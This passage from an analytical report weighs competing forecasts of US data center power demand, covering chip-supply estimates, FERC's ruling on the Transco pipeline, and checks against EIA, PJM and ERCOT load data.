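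With the updated figures, the 57 GW would require about 38 percent of world chip supply. That is well below the 64 to 75 percent of AI chips that other estimates place in the US, so chip supply no longer rules out the 57 GW. If IDC's GPU counts exclude chips sold abroad, as Smith and colleagues assume, world supply is larger and the share is even lower.

But London Economics's method is biased in the other direction, because it assumes that each chip draws its full power at the moment of peak demand. In the Berkeley Lab model, the average AI server draws only about 40 percent of its rated power, old chips retire, and the same IDC shipments support 59 GW of growth in peak demand. If the IDC series is a world total, as the comparison with Epoch AI's sales estimates suggests, then 57 GW would take almost all of those shipments, and London Economics's result would hold after all, though for a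 different reason.

The higher DIGITIMES count would reverse the answer again. Three-quarters of the DIGITIMES figure implies a US fleet 70 percent larger than the model's, which would support 106 GW. The 57 GW would then need about 40 percent of the world's chips and the 90 GW about 64 percent. Whether chips are scarce in this comparison therefore depends mostly on which shipment forecast is right and how heavily the chips are used.

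### The reply from federal regulators

In July 2025 environmental groups filed the study with FERC, which also approves interstate gas pipelines, to argue against a $1.5 billion expansion of the Transco gas pipeline in the Southeast. The pipeline company had submitted its own market study, which listed 271 proposed data centers in the region.

FERC approved the project on January 29, 2026, in an order included in a court filing published by Sierra Club (2026). FERC found that London Economics relied on "speculative assumptions" and supported its claim about duplicate requests only with anonymous quotations, not utility forecast data. FERC mentioned the chip finding in the order but did not assess it. In June 2026 the commission changed its position on the project's rates and reaffirmed the approval, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC advances three gas pipeline projects*.

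FERC gave the most weight to contracts, which it treats as the best evidence of need. Customers had signed ten agreements covering all of the expansion's capacity, nearly two-thirds of it for Duke Energy. These agreements show that Duke expects to burn the gas, but that expectation rests on its load forecast, which state regulators reviewed and the study questioned. The contracts are therefore not independent evidence that the data centers will open.

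The commission's criticism of the study's evidence on duplicates was fair, but other evidence suggests that developers do submit duplicate requests. Wilson and Meyer heard from forecasters that multiple applications are common. Joseph Dominguez, chief executive of the power company Constellation, had said publicly in May 2025 that the same project sometimes appears in several queues at once. Astrid Atkinson, a former Google engineering director who runs a grid software company, said that utilities receive five to ten times more requests than developers will build, as CIO Dive reported. Koomey's *New report out today*, which introduces a guide for regulators, lists inflated and duplicate requests as an open question that could lead to overestimates.

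London Economics's argument about who bears the risk doesn't depend on chip supply either. The firm puts the working life of a data center at about 15 years, compared with 30 to 40 for a gas plant and 35 for a pipeline. Other customers could therefore be left paying for equipment a campus no longer needs, even if every campus opens.

The 90 percent figure is based on outdated growth rates. Utility Dive still cited it in December 2025 as a reason to expect less data center load, although IDC's newest forecast at the time implied a share less than half as large by the same method.

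### BloombergNEF: more chips than power

BloombergNEF tracks announced data center sites, judges which will open and when, and adds up their capacity. In its July 2026 base case, US data center capacity rises to 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035, according to BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026). The 2030 figure is 52 percent higher than the one the firm published in December 2025, and the 2035 figure is 83 percent higher.

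The firm raised its forecast partly because installed capacity had passed 47 GW at the end of 2025, 16 percent above what it had expected, Utility Dive (2026) reported. But the main reason was that developers had announced another 101 GW of projects since December. Announcing a project commits a developer to little, and Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) notes that early-stage projects waiting in utility queues drove the December revision too. The base case therefore relies on some of the same data as the utilities' forecasts.

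BloombergNEF then added a second scenario based on an outlook for AI chip sales from Bloomberg Intelligence, another research arm of Bloomberg. It estimated how much data center capacity those chips would need if nothing else limited their use. In this scenario, 325 GW would be added worldwide between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW, or 64 percent, in the US. The US figure is 63 GW more than BloombergNEF expects developers to build there by 2033, a gap it attributes to limits on energy supply.

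Utility Dive describes the 207 GW as total US demand in 2033, while BloombergNEF calls it capacity added since 2023. BloombergNEF's description fits the numbers better. The base case grows from 118 GW in 2030 to 194 GW in 2035, which implies about 160 GW in 2033. If 207 GW were total demand, the gap would be about 47 GW, not 63 GW. If both figures measure additions, the base case adds 144 GW from 2023 to 2033, which leaves about 16 GW for data centers that already existed in 2023. The scenario also covers only AI servers, so including ordinary servers would widen the gap.

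BloombergNEF presents the chip scenario as an upper bound. Buyers have placed few firm orders for chips beyond 2028, so a sales outlook that runs to 2033 is mostly extrapolation. Only BloombergNEF's clients can see the full calculation, so it is harder to test than London Economics's four steps.

### Four ways to close a 63 GW gap

BloombergNEF lists four developments that could close the gap between the chips and the data centers, though any one of them would have to be large to do so alone.

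- **Faster replacement.** Companies could retire old chips sooner to make room for efficient new ones. By 2033 US operators would have to switch off another 63 GW of chips, on top of any retirements already in the scenario.
- **More chips abroad.** The US would have to take 44 percent of the new capacity (144 ÷ 325) instead of 64 percent. That is close to the share that London Economics considered realistic.
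- **Fewer chips sold.** US purchases would have to be 30 percent lower than in the scenario.
- **Faster construction.** Developers and power companies would have to build another 63 GW, or about 8 GW a year from 2026 to 2033, beyond a base case that already requires record growth.

These could also act together. For instance, if chip sales were 10 percent lower and the US share were 55 percent, the US would receive 161 GW and the gap would shrink to 17 GW.

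The firm bases its case for a power limit on how quickly the grid has connected data centers in the past. It estimates that the grid has never connected more than 10 GW in a year. The base case requires 147 GW of additions between 2025 and 2035, but ten years at the record pace would supply only 100 GW. The firm puts the shortfall at 48 GW, which would have to come from gas plants at the data centers. Tom's Hardware gives the record as 7.1 GW, which would raise the shortfall to about 76 GW.

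The base case needs on-site power before 2030. Capacity grows by 71 GW from 2025 to 2030, and five years of grid additions at the record rate would cover only 50 GW of that. The remaining 21 GW is close to the 22.5 GW of demand that Enverus expects on-site plants to serve over those years.

Developers have announced 124 GW of on-site gas plants for data centers, but BloombergNEF could find target dates for only 56 percent of that capacity, about 69 GW. Building seven-tenths of the 69 GW would be enough for the base case, but even all of it would fall short of the chip scenario, which would need around 96 GW by 2033 on top of record grid connections. BloombergNEF also doubts that there is enough credible on-site gas for the chip scenario unless the grid connects data centers faster.

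Some of the base case is uncertain for reasons other than electricity. Companies that have never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects, which total 87 GW. Companies outside the four largest cloud providers account for 138 GW of the 2035 total, and they take 8.4 years on average to plan and build a data center, compared with 5.3 years for the large four. At that speed, a project announced in 2026 would open around 2034. If many of these projects fail, the gap between chips and buildings would be wider than 63 GW, unless chip buyers noticed in time and ordered fewer.

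### Morgan Stanley's shortfall

The investment bank Morgan Stanley has the longest-running chip-based estimate on BloombergNEF's side of the argument. In November 2025 its analysts projected that US data centers would be 44 GW short of power through 2028, or about 13 GW short after counting faster sources such as on-site plants (*Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power*). In December they raised the projected shortfall to 47 GW because they expected Nvidia to sell more chips (*Morgan Stanley names key winners amid growing AI power gap*, 2025). By February 2026 the estimate was about 49 GW, against demand of 74 GW by 2028 (Morgan Stanley, *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck*, 2026). In August it was 38 GW for 2026 to 2028 (Lichtenberg, *Capital alone no longer clears a site*, 2026).

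Waggs (2026), an anonymous blogger, describes the June 2026 version of the bank's calculation in *Can the grid deliver the watts the chips have already ordered?* The analysts take their colleagues' forecast of chip shipments, convert it to eight-chip servers, and multiply by the manufacturer's rated power per server, such as 11.8 kW for Blackwell and 14.7 kW for Rubin. They add 10 percent for storage and a further amount for cooling, then assign 60 percent of the total to the US.

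That gives 67.6 GW of new US demand from 2026 to 2028. The analysts assume that a quarter of the data center capacity already under construction will not be finished, and subtract 15 GW for the rest. They subtract another 15 GW for connections the grid can still offer, which leaves the 38 GW. The investment site Webull gives the same calculation in rounded figures.

The shortfall is the difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to the chip forecast. If chip shipments were 20 percent lower, demand would fall to 54 GW and the shortfall would fall by more than a third, to 24 GW.

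The supply figure also leaves out anything developers have yet to start. Waggs reports a second version for 2026 to 2030, in which demand rises to 151.5 GW but supply stays at 30 GW, so the shortfall grows to 122 GW. Developers will start some data centers in 2027 and finish them by 2030. The 122 GW therefore measures how much building remains to be arranged and is not a forecast of chips without power.

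Morgan Stanley's own list of remedies closes most of the nearer gap. It includes gas turbines, fuel cells, sites beside nuclear plants and converted bitcoin mines, which already have grid connections. According to Waggs, the US would still be about 1 GW short by 2028 under the middle estimate for these remedies, and 11 GW short under the low estimate.

Construction delays suggest that buildings and power are the tighter limit for now. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts that only 50 to 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years will open on time. Local opposition adds to the delays. Morgan Stanley's analysts argue that opposition grows faster than project size, which is a particular problem because BloombergNEF counts more than 70 sites of a gigawatt or larger in the pipeline.

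### Constellation's doubts

Two months before London Economics's study appeared, Constellation's chief executive, Dominguez, made a similar argument about chips. On an earnings call in May 2025, he said that if Nvidia doubled its output and sent every chip to Texas, there still wouldn't be enough to support some of the load forecasts there, according to the transcript in Intrinsic Alpha's *Constellation Energy Corporation*. He also said that three grid operators with less than half of US demand were forecasting more growth than many consultants expected for the whole country.

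He gave no calculation, but the claim was plausible at the time. He described the Texas queue as growing from 20 GW in 2025 to more than 100 GW in 2030, or at least 16 GW a year. London Economics cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Nvidia would sell 4 million AI chips in 2024. At the study's 1.5 kW per chip, twice that number would add about 12 GW of load a year.

The claim no longer holds for those figures. At Nvidia's recent guidance of about $130 billion a quarter, and its estimate of $25 billion to $40 billion of revenue per gigawatt, a year of sales would equip 13 to 21 GW without any doubling. (Texas forecasts have grown as well, and no plausible number of chips would fill ERCOT's 474 GW of requests.)

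Constellation has reasons to favor both high and low forecasts. High forecasts help persuade investors that its nuclear plants will find buyers for their power. But Dominguez complained on the same call that some utilities were using inflated forecasts to win permission to build their own power plants, which would compete with Constellation's.

### Which assumptions decide the answer

London Economics and BloombergNEF differ on chip supply, the US share, and what they compare the chips with. Swapping the first two inputs between them shows how much each matters. The table extends London Economics's growth rates and power figures over BloombergNEF's period.

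| Chip supply, 2023 to 2033 | World (GW) | US at 50 percent (GW) | US at 64 percent (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| London Economics's assumptions | 127 | 63 | 81 |
| BloombergNEF's chip scenario | 325 | 163 | 207 |

BloombergNEF expects developers to add 144 GW in the US over these years. At either US share, London Economics's chip supply would be too small for that and BloombergNEF's would be more than enough. Chip supply therefore determines whether there is a shortage or a surplus, and the US share changes only its size. Morgan Stanley's figures also imply a surplus for the same reason. Its 151.5 GW for the US implies about 250 GW worldwide from 2026 to 2030, four times what London Economics allowed for 2025 to 2030.

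The remaining difference is that London Economics compared chip supply with utilities' load forecasts, while BloombergNEF compared it with its own estimate of what developers can build and power. Both could find a mismatch in the same year if utilities forecast more load than the chips could draw and the chips still needed more power than anyone could deliver.

BloombergNEF's capacity figures have to be converted to peak demand before they can be compared with the utilities' 90 GW. Tom's Hardware reports that the firm expects data centers to use about 12 percent of US electricity in 2030. Twelve percent of the 5,500 TWh that Smith and colleagues take from NERC is 660 TWh, close to their own figure of 649 TWh. At that level of use, the 118 GW of capacity would draw 75 GW on average and, assuming a load factor of 80 percent, about 94 GW at its peak. Peak demand is therefore about 80 percent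 of capacity, so the 71 GW of capacity that the base case adds from 2025 to 2030 would raise peak demand by about 57 GW.

BloombergNEF's chip scenario is 42 GW higher than its base case in 2030, according to Utility Dive. It could therefore add up to 113 GW of capacity over the same five years, or about 90 GW of peak demand, which equals the utilities' forecast. The utilities would be right only if this upper bound came true and there were enough power for all of it. In its base case, BloombergNEF expects much less load than the utilities do, as London Economics did. BloombergNEF's reason is that it thinks there will be a shortage of power rather than chips.

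## Checking the forecasts against electricity use so far

If the utilities' forecasts are right, US electricity use will rise 32 percent between 2025 and 2030, or 5.7 percent a year. The first of those five years is almost over, and use is growing less than half that fast. For most of 2026 the EIA estimated 2025 use at 4,195 TWh, but it has since revised that to 4,216 TWh. CNA reports that the agency expects use to grow 2.1 percent in 2026, to 4,306 TWh, and 1.5 percent in 2027, to 4,370 TWh.

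### National use

If electricity use grew by 5.7 percent a year, it would reach about 4,710 TWh in 2027, 340 TWh more than the EIA expects. If the EIA is right, use would have to grow by 8.4 percent a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach the total the utilities forecast.

The EIA's own errors have been much smaller than that. In September 2025 it forecast 4,187 TWh for 2025 and 4,305 TWh for 2026, according to Reuters' *US Power Use to Reach Record Highs in 25-26, EIA Says* (2025). The 2025 forecast was 0.7 percent too low. The 2026 forecast almost matches the latest estimate, although the EIA had cut it to 4,248 TWh by May, as DiSavino reported for Reuters. A 1 percent error in 2027 would be about 44 TWh.

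Weather distorts growth rates for single years. The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) attributes the growth in 2026 to commercial demand and a hot summer, and expects households to use less electricity in 2027 because it assumes a milder summer. The effect is larger over shorter periods. US electric output in the week to July 4, 2026 was 7.7 percent higher than a year earlier, but over the full 52 weeks it was up only 2.3 percent, according to the Edison Electric Institute's *America's Electric Grid Delivered Record-Breaking Output as Heat Dome Blanketed the Nation* (2026). The average of the EIA's growth rates for 2026 and 2027, 1.8 percent, is therefore a better guide than the rate for either year alone.

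The EIA's outlook also casts doubt on the chip-based estimate. The EIA expects electricity sales to the commercial sector, which includes data centers, shops and offices, to rise by 97 TWh, from 1,503 TWh in 2025 to 1,600 TWh in 2027, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos batirá en 2026 su tercer récord seguido* (2026). In the Berkeley Lab model, data centers alone add roughly 140 TWh over the same two years, or about 120 TWh after allowing for servers that start running partway through a year.

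The EIA's forecast may be too low, the model's may be too high, or shops and offices may use less electricity. On-site generation could also explain the difference, because sales figures exclude power that customers generate themselves. Another 3 GW of on-site plants running throughout 2027 would supply 26 TWh.

### What a slow start can show

Forecasters expect much of the growth to come late in the period, so two slow years don't refute their forecasts. If the yearly increase doubled every year and added up to 32 percent by 2030, electricity use would rise by about 44 TWh in 2026 and 87 TWh in 2027, less in total than the 154 TWh the EIA expects. But it would also have to rise by almost 700 TWh in 2030 alone, an average of 79 GW, and BloombergNEF estimates that the grid has never connected more than 10 GW of data centers in a year.

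New campuses also take time to fill. PJM (2025) assumes that a data center needs at least 36 months after coming online to reach full demand. If a 300 MW campus opens in January 2027 and PJM counts 70 percent of its capacity, its demand would reach 210 MW at the start of 2030. With a steady rise, the campus would use 0.3 TWh in 2027 and 1.8 TWh in 2030, so even if the forecast is right, the 2027 statistics would include only a sixth of the campus's full annual use.

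The same delay means the forecasts can be tested earlier. Under PJM's assumption, a campus must open by mid-2027 to reach full load by summer 2030, and one that opens in mid-2029 would reach only a third of its load by then. Since construction takes 1.5 to 2.5 years in Texas, developers should already be building most of the campuses that will use substantial power in 2030. Even EPRI's high scenario, which includes all of those campuses, is below the utilities' 90 GW.

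National electricity use will become a strong test of the forecasts by the end of 2028. If it grows by 2 percent that year, it would have to grow by almost 12 percent in both 2029 and 2030 to reach the total the utilities forecast.

### Summer peaks in Texas and PJM

Regional forecasts can be compared with actual peaks every summer. PJM and ERCOT both set records in 2026.

| Forecast | Forecast peak (GW) | Actual peak (GW) | Actual compared with forecast |
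|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, summer 2025 | 154.0 | 161.3 | 5% higher |
| PJM, summer 2026 | 156.4 | 168.2 | 8% higher |
| ERCOT, summer 2026, seasonal outlook | 92.2 | 91.3 | 1% lower |
| ERCOT, summer 2026, long-term forecast of April 2026 | 112 | 91.3 | 18% lower |

The PJM forecasts come from its summer readiness report (PJM, 2026), and the ERCOT outlook comes from CultureMap Dallas' *ERCOT braces for record-breaking power demand across Texas this summer* (2026). The ERCOT peak is from July 22. *Despite record summer demand, solar, storage kept ERCOT prices low* (Wamsted and Feaster, 2026) reports new peaks in both July and August, so the season's highest load may have been slightly above 91.3 GW.

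The April forecast, which the Texas commission declined to use, was higher mainly because it included the load that utilities had reported for large customers.

Texas demand is still growing quickly. The 2025 peak was 83.7 GW, below the 2023 record, and the 2026 peak was 7.6 GW higher. DiGangi (2026), in *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs*, reports that ERCOT's weekly average peaks exceeded the 2023 record in each of the six weeks after late July. The increase was therefore not limited to one hot afternoon. But ERCOT's forecast to FERC has a peak of 138.9 GW in 2030, which would take nearly 12 GW of growth in each of the next four years.

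The results for energy use are similar. The equipment maker Hitachi Energy estimates that Texas demand grew by 9 percent in the six months to March 2026, nearly five times the national rate, according to BIC Magazine. That is between Enverus's forecast of 3.9 percent a year and the 15.1 percent in the published outlook, and a cold winter probably raised it. DiSavino's *La consommation d'électricité aux États-Unis devrait atteindre des niveaux records* reports that the EIA cut its forecast for 2027 growth from 14 percent to 6 percent after the governor paused new data center connections.

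Peak demand in Texas understates how much electricity large customers use. ERCOT bases each customer's transmission charges on its demand during the 15 minutes of highest grid demand in each of the four summer months, so customers that draw less from the grid at those times pay less. Nieboer's *Load at Play* (2026) says some large users probably did this on the day of the July record by curtailing operations, discharging batteries or switching to their own generators. Annual energy use is therefore a better measure of data center demand in Texas than the summer peak.

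PJM's summer forecast was too low in both years, but this is weak evidence about data centers because the forecast assumes normal weather. *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026) reports that PJM's index of heat and humidity reached an all-time high on the day of the 2026 peak. PJM metered 162.7 GW that day. The 168.2 GW in the table adds back the load that customers shed when PJM called on them to reduce their use.

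*Review of Summer 2025 Loads* (Mooney, 2025) describes how PJM's staff separate weather from other errors by rerunning the model with the actual weather. Suppose the model forecast 156 GW for a normal summer and 165 GW when rerun with the actual heat, and the region reached 168 GW. Weather would explain 9 GW of the 12 GW error, and the other 3 GW would come from something the model missed, such as faster data center growth.

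### Data centers in PJM and Virginia

PJM now also checks its forecasts of data center load directly. For July 2025, PJM (2026) compares the load that utilities reported with the forecast PJM had made that January. The four zones with both figures reported 8.2 GW, 8 percent more than the 7.6 GW forecast. Load was 12 percent above forecast in Dominion's zone and 14 percent above in Commonwealth Edison's, in northern Illinois, but 2 percent below in AEP's and 12 percent below in that of New Jersey's Public Service Electric and Gas.

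This test covers six months, and most of the load was already running when PJM made the forecast, while the 2030 forecast depends on campuses that do not exist yet. In PJM's *Planning*, the evaluation of utilities' requests in 2025 showed data centers adding up to about 30 GW between 2025 and 2030. In October 2026, *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* (Souder 2026) put the data center load already on the system at about 11 GW. That is 2.8 GW more than the four zones reported 15 months earlier, though part of the increase may come from zones that had not reported. Adding 30 GW by the summer of 2030 would now require about 7 GW a year, three times the recent pace.

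Virginia has the longest record of data center growth, because Dominion's zone has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Certrec's *Commercial Electricity Sales Have Soared in Virginia, Driven by Data Centers* reports a summer peak of 23.9 GW in the zone in 2025, 23 percent higher than in 2019, which is growth of 3.5 percent a year. The utilities' national forecast has the country's summer peak growing by 3.7 percent a year from 2025 to 2030, slightly faster than the peak in Dominion's zone grew from 2019 to 2025.

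The zone's winter peak grew almost twice as fast, by 45 percent in six years. Cold weather and electric heating may explain some of that. But data centers use a similar amount of power all year, so their load is easier to see when air conditioners are off. Growth in demand during mild months such as April and October would therefore be better evidence of data center load than a summer record.

### Why nobody has a national meter reading

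Each large data center has its own meter, but no one publishes the readings as a national total. The EIA's sales figures combine data centers with other commercial customers. Utilities know what each site uses but treat it as confidential, and PJM withholds figures that would reveal a single customer's load. Many of PJM's zones have reported no past data center load. In 2024 PJM lacked the hourly data it needed to remove data centers from its load history, a step that keeps its statistical model from counting their growth twice. Boyd (2026) also warns in *Data Center Accuracy Report* that some of the earlier forecasts in the comparison may include other large customers.

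Grid meters also miss load served by on-site plants, and they can miss a site's load for hours while it runs on backup generators. In July 2026, a transmission fault in Northern Virginia caused data centers to move more than 3 GW to backup generation within seconds, according to Nieboer, though the computers presumably kept running.

Researchers have to estimate even data centers' past electricity use. The Berkeley Lab and S&P Global Energy figures for 2025 differ by 132 TWh, which is more than the EIA expects all US electricity use to grow in 2026.

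### Errors in both directions

The Berkeley Lab researchers have lowered their estimates of past electricity use. Smith and colleagues now estimate 192 TWh for 2024, at the low end of the range in the lab's previous report, and their estimates for earlier years are slightly below the old ones. Most of the change came from lower reported GPU shipments for 2023 and 2024 and from new assumptions about how much power inference servers draw. Their 2028 forecast of 464 TWh is still in the middle of the previous range.

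BloombergNEF, by contrast, forecast too little data center capacity for the end of 2025. The largest difference was in Texas, which had 8.9 GW instead of the forecast 7.4 GW, according to Utility Dive.

The two errors are partly compatible because BloombergNEF measures capacity and Berkeley Lab estimates energy. More capacity can open while the servers inside use less electricity than expected. In PJM, for example, BloombergNEF counts about 16 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, roughly twice the peak load that the four zones reported that summer. A forecaster who converted the 16 GW to load by assuming a high rate of use would overestimate demand, even with an accurate count of buildings.

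### Indicators to watch

Four measurements would help settle whether the utilities' 90 GW will appear.

| Indicator | Reading by late 2026 | What a change would show |
|---|---|---|
| Energized load compared with contracted load | AEP had 18 GW of data center commitments for 2030, and 1.7 GW of load in its PJM zone in July 2025 | If load rises toward the commitments, developers are building and filling their campuses. If it stalls, the contracts overstate demand. |
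| Data center capacity connected to the grid each year | At most 10 GW in any past year | The utilities' forecast needs about 18 GW of new peak load a year. At 10 GW a year, growth by 2030 would be limited to about 50 GW. |
| Chip shipments, converted to gigawatts | Nvidia's guidance for the current quarter would equip 3 to 5 GW worldwide | If US shipments support 35 to 45 percent more AI servers than the Berkeley Lab model has, chips no longer limit the forecast. |
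| On-site gas plants in operation | 2 GW in mid-2026, with 5 to 13 GW expected by the end of 2027 | More plants would mean that chips are running without adding to utilities' load. |

The AEP comparison is rough because the commitments also cover its territory outside PJM. Applications alone are a poor indicator. *Oncor weighs impact of Texas data center freeze* (Penrod, 2026) reports that one Texas utility has requests for nearly 300 GW, more than three times the ERCOT grid's record peak.

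The measurements are more informative in combination. If chip shipments grow while grid connections and on-site plants do not, the chips are going abroad, replacing older ones or waiting for power. If campuses connect on schedule but their load stays low, developers asked for more power than they needed. If load rises without a matching rise in shipments, that would suggest companies are running their servers harder or keeping old ones longer.

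Grid operators could use the same evidence to correct their forecasts. In a plan for PJM, Charles River Associates (2026) proposes setting the forecast's total from a top-down estimate and using project lists only for location and timing. Projects beyond that total might be late, move elsewhere, use their own power, fill up more slowly or never open.

PJM plans to publish its accuracy report every May. The 2027 edition should be the first to cover a summer that PJM forecast under its stricter rules for counting data centers.
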